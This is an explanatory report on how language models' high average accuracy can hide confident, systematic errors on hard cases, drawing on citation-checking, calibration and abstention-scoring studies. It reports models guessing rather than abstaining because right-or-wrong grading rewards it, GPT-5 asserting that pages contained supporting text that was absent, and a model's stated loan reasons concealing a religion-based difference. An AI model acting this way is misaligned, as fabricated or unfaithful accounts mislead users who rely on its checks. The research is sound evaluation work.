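# Whether AI accuracy on easy cases hides systematic errors on hard ones, and why users miss them

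## How an average score can conceal failure on hard cases

Developers and outside testers measure large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by giving them a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. The share of right answers is the model's accuracy, which is often the figure the public sees when a new version comes out. Accuracy depends on how well the model does on each type of question and on how many questions of each type the test contains. If most of the questions are easy, a model can get a large share of the hard ones wrong and still score well above 90%.

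A good average can make people who use a model every day less careful about checking its answers. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, people easily catch obvious fabrications but miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, and they may stop checking altogether if a model is accurate often enough. Someone who has seen forty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one, even if it is the first answer to a difficult question.

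### A thousand cases

Testers who want more detail than an average gives divide a test into strata, which are groups of items with similar difficulty or similar agreement among people, and score each one separately. Designers sort the items by how often people get them right or by how much human raters agree, or they build some items to be harder than others. By the chosen measure, an easy case is one likely to get a right answer, and a hard case is one likely to get a wrong answer even though a right one exists.

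Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 cases, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard, judged by how often people get them right. The model gets 98% of the easy cases right and 55% of the hard ones. Its developer then releases a new version, which gets 99% of the easy cases right and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Old version, right | Old version, wrong | New version, right | New version, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
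| Easy cases (900) | 882 | 18 | 891 | 9 |
| Hard cases (100) | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| All cases (1,000) | 937 | 63 | 941 | 59 |

The old version has an overall accuracy of 93.7%, but 45 of its 63 errors fall in the tenth of cases that are hard. The new version raises overall accuracy to 94.1% but does worse on the hard cases. If the hard cases are yes-or-no questions, the new version does no better on them than random guessing.

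Overall accuracy here is 0.9 times the accuracy on easy cases plus 0.1 times the accuracy on hard ones, so a one-point gain on easy cases offsets a nine-point loss on hard ones. The new version could have fallen to 46% on hard cases and still matched the old one's overall accuracy. A model that got every hard case wrong would still score 88.2% overall if it got 98% of the easy ones right.

Those weights come from the test, and a user's own mix of questions may look quite different. Somebody who deals with the easy questions alone and brings the model only the awkward ones might have a mix nearer half and half. For that person the old version is right 76.5% of the time and the new one 74.5%, so the upgrade is a step back. The mix also matters for checking. A user who checks a random hundred of the old version's answers will come across about six errors, and a user who checks exactly the hard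 hundred will come across 45. (This supposes that the user can tell which hundred those are, which is a lot to suppose.)

A similar pattern has appeared in legal work. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions, corrupted some of them, and measured what share of the corrupted ones each model flagged. The easy corruption swapped in a citation from an unrelated document, while the hard one kept the right case and changed only the page number. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, flagged 99.2% of the easy corruptions and 47.9% of the hard ones. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 99.8% and 44.3%. In a test with nine easy corruptions for every hard one, the newer model would score about 0.2 points higher overall, despite flagging a smaller share of the hard ones.

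Part of that drop may reflect a general tendency to flag less, since Sonnet 4.6 also flagged fewer of the sound citations (7.7%, against 12.8% for Sonnet 4). Newer models don't always do worse. In the same experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong page numbers, while the older GPT-4.1 caught 38.4%. A single average would show neither the drop between the Sonnet models nor the gain between the GPT models.

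A stratum's score is also an average. When the new version in the example goes from 55 right to 50, it may have lost five cases, or lost fifteen and gained ten. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study these losses in small open models. They call them "negative flips", items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one of their examples, the models were asked which animal is the loudest on Earth. The old model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and the new one gave the howler monkey.

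In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues pointed out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of tumour, so a model can do well on the label overall but badly on one kind. They measured performance differences of up to 20% on subsets that matter to patients. Industry leaderboards still rarely give scores by subset, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

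### Confidence and abstention

A wrong answer does less damage if the model also reports low confidence in it. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. The model may state this probability, or researchers may infer it from its outputs. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) collected confidence levels from eleven models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points on average.

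This figure can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Suppose the old version in the example gives 95% confidence for each of its 1,000 answers. Its overconfidence over the whole test is 1.3 points, which looks excellent, but it is overconfident by 40 points on the hard cases and underconfident by three points on the easy ones. Psychologists found the same combination in people in the 1970s and called it the hard-easy effect.

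Many tests give a model no credit for abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, so guessing is better than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing of this kind reward guessing, and that this is one reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only when *p* is above one half.

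Accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that declines when it lacks the answer from one that makes something up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, uses a net score that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current model, leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. That implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined, or was only partly right, on the other 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to somewhat more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is 4%.

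*BoardSafety* (2026) tests whether models can judge the safety of scenarios about electronic development boards. In 41 scenarios, the description omits information needed for the verdict, and the correct response is to point this out. Google's small open model Gemma-3-12B had an overall accuracy of 69% but got eight of those 41 right. None of the other five models did better on them, and all of them usually gave a definite verdict instead.

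### Three meanings of "hard"

The thousand-case example did not define "hard", a word people use in three ways. They may mean that they expect failure, for example on adding three-digit numbers against the clock, which feels like work and which economists have long paid volunteers to do to measure effort. They may mean that models do fail, whatever anybody expected. In early 2026, the software company Opper ran its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but 42 of the 53 models recommended walking. People may also mean that experts disagree, as when two experienced teachers give the same essay a B and a C.

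A task that people consider easy can be hard for a model. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight of the tasks that economists use in effort experiments. All the models did the additions without error, but they correctly counted the zeros in a grid of 150 digits only 27.2% of the time, though economists regard counting as the less demanding task. That figure is also an average, and the best model scored 85%. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, explains that researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", meaning that the boundary between what a model can and cannot do is not where a person would draw it.

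Asking the model which questions are difficult is not much help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well models could predict the difficulty of exam questions for real students. GPT-5's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the students' results (1 would be a perfect ordering), and the older GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.44.

If "hard" means "models fail", what counts as hard also depends on when the models were tested. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the experts who built Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions, tried every question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly. When the test came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% right. That score followed almost directly from how the questions were chosen, and it describes the models of that time.

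A contested case is one on which informed people disagree. Some contested cases have a right answer, such as a disputed diagnosis that a later biopsy settles, while others, such as the essay's grade, may have none. Models tend to depart from human judgment on contested cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether two human readers had classified them alike, then compared thirteen models with a third reader. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with the third reader was about 0.89 on texts the first two had classified alike and 0.66 on the others. But the third reader is also less predictable on texts that divided the first two, so the lower figure doesn't measure model error alone.

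The same doubt applies to a smaller result that closely resembles the thousand-case example. On 100 samples in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human consensus on 3 of the 79 that the annotators found clear and on 6 of the 21 that they were unsure about. Two thirds of the disagreements are in about a fifth of the samples, but the six in that group may not be errors.

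### One question asked ten times

Suppose that somebody puts one yes-or-no question to a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. If seven answers are right and three are wrong, the error is random. It varies from one attempt to the next, and taking the majority answer gets rid of it. If all ten are wrong, the error is systematic: it recurs in the same direction when the user repeats the question or asks about similar cases. Repetition is then worse than useless, because ten identical answers look like confirmation. (Statisticians treat the two parts formally as variance and bias.)

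In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 719 hypotheses from business research journals. They asked it ten times whether each hypothesis was true and counted an answer as right if it matched the published study's finding. The model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, right four to nine times on 9.2%, and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. About 20% of all its answers were wrong, so roughly seven in ten of the wrong answers came from hypotheses it never got right.

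The errors were also mostly in one direction. Accuracy was 16.4% on hypotheses that the studies had failed to support, so the model was mostly answering yes regardless of the hypothesis. The overall accuracy of 80% hides this. Published studies can be wrong, which makes the exact figures somewhat uncertain, but hardly enough to explain such a wide gap.

Newer models still make random errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google DeepMind test, has 136 families of four prompts each, all on tasks that people find elementary, and credits a model with a family only if it is right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got credit for 92.4% of the families, whereas the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% if one right answer was enough. Even a small error rate can produce such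 a gap. A model with a 98% chance of success on each independent attempt would get ten out of ten on only 82% of questions.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter version of the ten-fold test, counting an error as self-consistent only if fifteen further samples all repeat it in substance. Comparing a model's own answers cannot expose such an error, but a second judge, either another model or a person, might do so if it does not make the same mistakes. Two judges have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items, or give the same wrong answer, more often than chance predicts.

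The user is usually the last person to judge an AI's answer. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and the error-catching rate is the share of the AI's errors on which the user still reaches the right answer. A user who reaches the right answer on 21 of the old version's 63 errors has a rate of one third. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all* describes an older study in which volunteers typically mistook between 10% and 40% of the chatbots' wrong answers for right ones.

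### Four views of the gap

Some researchers hold that high accuracy on ordinary cases hides confident and often systematic failure on hard ones. Others emphasize that users misjudge which cases are easy for a model and so do not look where the errors are. A more optimistic view is that better models are closing the gap between easy and hard cases. Its defenders can point to results such as those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A fourth view is that many of the supposed failures are contested cases with no single right answer, so a test that marks answers right or wrong is partly measuring disagreement among people.

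## The view that high accuracy hides confident failure on hard cases

On this view, a high average conceals confident failure on hard cases. If most everyday requests are easy, then published averages and a user's own experience both mainly reflect easy cases. Accuracy falls steeply on hard cases, but the model answers them in the same tone, so a user who by then has good reason to trust it gets no warning. The errors are therefore concentrated in the hard cases, where people most want help.

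Each step of the argument needs its own evidence. A model that was much less accurate on hard questions would do little harm if it answered them with "I don't know", or if nobody asked them. Some of the clearest evidence for the fall in accuracy comes from law.

### Right case, wrong page

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Searching a case database exposes most invented citations. Verma's citation study concerns an error that this search does not catch, in which the case exists but the cited page does not support the claim. Verma gave each model a paragraph from a legal document with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole cited document if the citation named no page. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the citation supported the claim, and give a reason.

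Verma's easy items cite an unrelated document, and the hard ones change only the page number. In a middle group, the new citation is another case cited earlier in the same document, so the legal subject stays roughly the same. "Hard" here means that the wrong text has a lot in common with the right one, not that models had failed on these items before, so the definition does not guarantee a drop in accuracy.

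The drop was still large. On court opinions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught 99.2% of the easy errors, 81.2% of the middle group and 36.5% of the hard ones. Verma also tested the models on legal briefs, which lawyers write to argue one side of a case, and every model did better on the wrong pages there.

| Model | Briefs: wrong case caught | Briefs: wrong page caught | Briefs: sound citations flagged | Opinions: wrong page caught | Opinions: sound citations flagged |
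|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7% | 64.0% | 14.6% | 48.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 79.6% | 50.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

The share of errors caught, known as recall, is a poor guide by itself, because a model that flagged every citation would have a recall of 100%. GPT-4o catches nearly as many wrong pages in briefs as GPT-5.4 with reasoning, but it also flags half of the sound citations. Opus 4.6 rarely raises a false alarm and misses nearly half of the wrong pages. In a filing with 200 citations, ten of them with a wrong page, Opus 4.6 would catch about five of the ten and flag about ten sound ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch about eight and flag 27. (Only 145 citations in the briefs gave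 a page number at all, so small differences between models in that column mean little.)

Changing a page number does not always make a citation wrong, because a court may make the same point on two pages. To check the labels, Verma asked three legal analysts to label 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs without seeing the intended answers. Their labels matched the intended ones 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs. Even if 12 of every 100 wrong-page citations from the opinions were actually correct, and Opus 4.6 accepted all 12, it would have caught only 36.5 of the other 88, or 41%. Faulty labels can therefore explain at most a small part of the drop.

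The models' explanations are as worrying as their scores. One passage quoted a rule that "statements must be analyzed in context" from a case about bonds for a Trump casino. The citation had been altered to point to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" something very similar, but the words it gave are not on that page. It may have been recalling the court's opinion instead of reading the page. In roughly two thirds of the wrong-page items it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page contained supporting text.

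Part of the failure came from the wording of Verma's original prompt. A longer prompt told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page and not to accept a citation merely because the topic fits. With that prompt, recall on wrong pages in briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3% for Opus 4.6 and from 82.0% to 89.0% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Verma concludes that the longer prompt made models more suspicious of every citation, not better at telling good from bad. That fits GPT-4o mini, whose recall rose by 21 points while its false alarms rose by 20. It fits Opus 4.6 much less well, because its false alarms rose by less than two points. Opus 4.6, at least, already had some ability to tell good citations from bad that the ordinary prompt had not drawn out.

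### Seventy-nine clear cases and twenty-one uncertain ones

The citation study sorts items by how its designer made them, while a small table in *Biases in the Blind Spot* sorts them by how sure people were. The paper mainly looks for factors, such as an applicant's gender, that change a model's decisions on jobs, loans and university places without appearing in its stated reasons. This required a second model to read each explanation and judge whether it cited the factor as a reason. To test candidate models, two of the researchers labelled 100 explanations themselves and marked each judgment as "clearly" or "maybe". The difference between mentioning a factor and citing it as a reason is subtle. For example, an explanation may mention that a loan is for debt consolidation without giving that as a reason for the decision, and models often counted the mention as a reason.

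GPT-5.2 departed from the human consensus on three of the clear items and six of the uncertain ones, for error rates of 3.8% and 28.6%. The other four models in the table also did worse on the uncertain items, with error rates from 23.8% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 47.6% (Claude Sonnet 4), compared with 5.1% to 10.1% on the clear ones.

The size of the gap is hard to estimate from 21 items, because each one shifts the error rate by almost five percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.2's 28.6% runs from 11% to 52%, and the interval for the clear items runs from about 1% to 11%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If GPT-5.2's nine errors had fallen at random among the 100 items, six or more would have landed in the uncertain group about once in 400 tries. The agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all judged the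 same 21 explanations and some of the departures may not be mistakes.

### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that two stages of a model's development lead it to answer even when it is probably wrong.

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on such facts after this first stage is at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. This is a reason to expect errors to be concentrated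 on rare facts, though the proof covers the model only before further training.

Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this because even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer containing some made-up information.

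The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average. This simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

Take *t* = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it earns 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, the same as for abstaining. At 60% it loses 0.6 points on average, whereas right-or-wrong grading would have paid it 0.6. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would move the break-even point down to two thirds. The formula gives 3.)

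In the thousand-case example, the old version got 937 cases right and 63 wrong, so with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer it scores 937 − 189 = 748. If it abstained on all 100 hard cases, it would get 882 right and 18 wrong, for a score of 882 − 54 = 828. But its accuracy would fall from 93.7% to 88.2%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would release the version that guesses.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result from testing four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

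| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

When they did not have the right answer, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong one about 97% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 a little under half the time. The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%. It also cut the right ones from 71% to 61%, so the safer system would score ten points lower on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy.

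When Kalai and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored less than the zero they would have earned by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt had told the models to answer only if they were more than 75% confident.

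Stating the rule has even less effect on small models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were reacting to the wording of the prompt and hardly at all to the stakes set by the threshold. Without the added line, some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the rule unless their estimate of being right had changed.

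Kalai and colleagues show that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and it is reasonable to infer that developers who compete on accuracy end up with models that guess, but this does not prove that the grading caused the guessing. A model fully optimized for such grading would never abstain, and real models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 27B, when its instructions set no confidence threshold, tended to decline to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold is well above zero, but low for a user who wants to rely on the answer. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA also suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

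### Scoring in 2026

Some tests now penalize errors. The best known is Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point per error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test started, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leader now scores 67, but on a version from which Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

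This score is now also part of a headline ranking, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues thought more important than adding another specialist test. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main index and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks in the 2025 survey. In law, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

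Researchers have also used this idea in smaller evaluations. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering and subtracts four points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or above. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled form of the same rule to score models and to train some of them. With a threshold of 0.85, a right answer adds 0.15 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.85. The paper cautions that even with this incentive, a model's confidence may not match its real chance of being right.

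The change is partial, since most of the forty or so evaluations that Artificial Analysis lists still measure how much a model gets right or gets done. Fewer evaluations have adopted the proposal to state the penalty in the question than have adopted the penalty itself. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, for example, withholds its scoring rule from the products to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state a threshold either.

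### How well the steps hold

The fall in accuracy is the best-supported step. Verma found it in all fourteen model configurations and in two kinds of document, and it is too large for faulty labels to explain. But the result covers only one task, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The table of clear and uncertain items is consistent with the fall but adds little evidence for it.

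The claim that most use is easy remains an assumption, because none of these studies measures how often people bring a model easy and hard questions. The closest figures are from Verma, where 36% of the case citations in the court opinions and 23% of those in the briefs gave a page number, so most citations could not contain a wrong-page error. But a citation without a page number can still misstate what a case decided, and Verma does not claim that the altered citations match the mistakes that lawyers or models make. If the people who use a model most have learned to bring it their hardest work, their experience already includes many hard cases.

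Models differ in whether they answer anyway. Three of the four tested on SimpleQA nearly always did, while Gemini 4 Carbon seldom does on AA-Omniscience. The citation study cannot show whether models would otherwise have expressed doubt, because its prompt allowed only a yes or no.

GPT-5's rationales, which assure the reader of what the page "expressly states", give some support to the claim about tone. Showing that GPT-5's tone is the same whether it is right or wrong would also require knowing how often it writes this way when it is right. *Biases in the Blind Spot* gives an example suggesting that an assured explanation may be worth little. Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications with the same financial details but a one-sentence difference about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed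 that same ratio. A later section compares measured confidence, which is separate from tone, with difficulty.

If a model is less accurate on hard cases but keeps answering them, its errors will be concentrated there. Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 bad citations, 90 to the wrong case and 10 to the wrong page. At its recall rates on briefs, Opus 4.6 would miss between two and three of the 90 and between four and five of the 10. Wrong pages would therefore rise from a tenth of the errors before the check to about two thirds after it.

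These are not necessarily the cases where people most need help. Most of the wrong-page items contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of them. It would also have flagged some sound citations in which the writer had trimmed or adapted the quotation, but a person could sort those out quickly. Checking whether a sentence is on a page takes patience but no legal training. A lawyer may skip this check because it looks too simple for a capable model to get wrong.

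## The view that people misjudge which cases are easy for a model

On this view, a good average can hide many errors, including some on questions that look simple to the user. Someone who checks only the answers to questions that look hard will miss those errors, so no group of answers is safe to leave unchecked.

In the thousand-case example, a user who checked exactly the hard hundred would still miss the old version's 18 errors on easy cases. Now suppose the user checks a hundred cases that look hard, but only half of them belong to the hard hundred. The answers in those cases contain about 24 of the 63 errors, so the user misses about 39, more than twice as many as with perfect sorting.

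### Thirty-two models on a human scale

Much of the case for this view goes back to a study in *Nature*, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. The models, including GPT-4, came out between 2020 and 2023, so the results describe older models. Some had been trained only to continue a text, while others had been trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

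Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by how hard people expect an item to be. In the first of two surveys, paid online participants attempted some of the items and judged their difficulty. For each of five tasks, the researchers then chose a measure that matched those expectations and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means people expect the average person to fail about 35% of the time.

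| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 50 |
| Geography | How little known the city is | The most populous city within 27 km of Toronto | 92 |
| Science | Human ratings | What shining a light through a diamond can do | 37 |
| Transforming text | Length and amount of change | Picking out the domain of an email address | 39 |

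Every model answered every item in 15 wordings, producing about 4.2 million answers. A program classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer could be an admission of ignorance, a refusal, or text that did not answer the question, so the category is wider than abstention.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in all the models, as expected under the previous view, but the models also made errors on easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

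These scattered errors are awkward for users even when there are few of them. Suppose one model gets the easiest 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, while another gets 70% right, spread over the whole range of difficulty. The second is more accurate, but users can tell which answers to rely on only with the first. Zhou and colleagues call the match between a model's errors and human difficulty "difficulty concordance". They found no apparent improvement in it as models became larger and better at following instructions.

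Newer models were right more often, but they also gave wrong answers where older ones had given avoidant ones. GPT-4 avoided almost nothing, so nearly all of its failures were wrong answers. Part of this change is less alarming because much of the early models' avoidance was unusable text rather than sensible refusal, though users could still easily see that such text was not an answer. With a few weak exceptions, models did not avoid harder questions more often, so whether a model answered told users little about whether it could answer correctly.

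The wording of a question also affected accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a right one to "3913 + 92 =". Models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording, but still somewhat sensitive at every level of difficulty. Some wordings worked unusually well on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a user who kept a wording because it worked on a hard question could get more wrong answers to easy ones.

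In the second survey, participants marked each model answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They marked wrong answers as correct at almost every level of difficulty. This error was rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort. Engadget's figure of 10% to 40% comes from this study. Participants could tell which items were hard, but they did not become suspicious enough to make up for the models' higher error rate on them. A later section covers more recent experiments on catching errors, which used newer models and sometimes experts.

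Most participants in both surveys were not experts, which raises the difficulty scores for geography and graduate science. A chemist would presumably catch more of the chemistry errors. The study also left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, which are now the norm. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that *Nature* took more than a year to publish the study, by which time GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3 were available. The expert thought the conclusions might well hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used similar technology, but did not say the same of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

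### Do newer models still fail on easy cases?

In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures from four models that were not in the study, including o1-preview. It unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These examples show that a reasoning model can fail on an easy item after solving a hard one, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose them to illustrate such failures.

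Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on models from 2025 or 2026, but several narrower studies cover parts of it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked simple tests that models had supposedly mastered and removed the faulty questions. Many of the models' apparent errors were errors in the answer key, but almost every leading model still made some real mistakes on almost every test.

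Models also remain sensitive to wording, some much more than others. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on all ten slightly different versions of an instruction. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40%. On Humanity's First Exam, the best model of late 2026 did far better than GPT-4 did on easy anagrams, but it still made errors in about one in thirteen families of elementary prompts.

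Some visual tasks that are easy for people are hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate regions in an image, with five items of each kind. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 got nine of the 85 items right and Claude Fable 5 got three, although both do very well on reasoning and coding tests. GPT-5.5 still got two right without the image, so seeing it added only about seven correct answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. A person who expected these models to find the tasks as easy as people do would have been wrong about nearly all of them, but might soon have noticed because the models failed so often.

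### An economics exam with irrelevant information

If human difficulty is an unreliable guide, a user might ask the model which questions are easy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested how well that works when a question contains irrelevant information. The experiment used sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Each problem had a clean version and one with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Akimitsu posed each version with and without a request for an explanation.

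Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered all four versions of each problem five times. A separate model graded the answers against the verified ones. Accuracy was 58.7% on the clean problems, and the irrelevant passage lowered it by 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 18). Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, one of them by 27.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

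Reasoning and explaining did not clearly reduce the effect of the irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points of accuracy and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, but the passage lowered it by as much as before. With an explanation requested, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 85.9% of responses to the clean problems and 84.6% of responses to problems with the passage. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have had little chance of noticing the passage's effect.

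In separate conversations, Akimitsu had each model rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table sorts the model-problem pairs into four groups of roughly similar size by the model's rating of the clean version.

| Model's rating | Right, clean version | Right, with irrelevant passage | Loss in points | Pairs never solved in clean form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
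| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The passage lowered accuracy nearly three times as much on the problems that models rated easiest as on those they rated hardest. Part of the gap arises because a model cannot lose accuracy on a problem it never solves, and such problems make up three times as large a share of the hardest group as of the easiest. If they count as zero loss, the average loss on the remaining problems is about 20.5 points in the easiest group and 10.6 in the hardest, so the ratio falls from nearly three to about two. The trend also weakens in Akimitsu's own check. It becomes statistically marginal without the never-solved pairs, and chance could explain it once pairs with a success rate below 20% are also removed.

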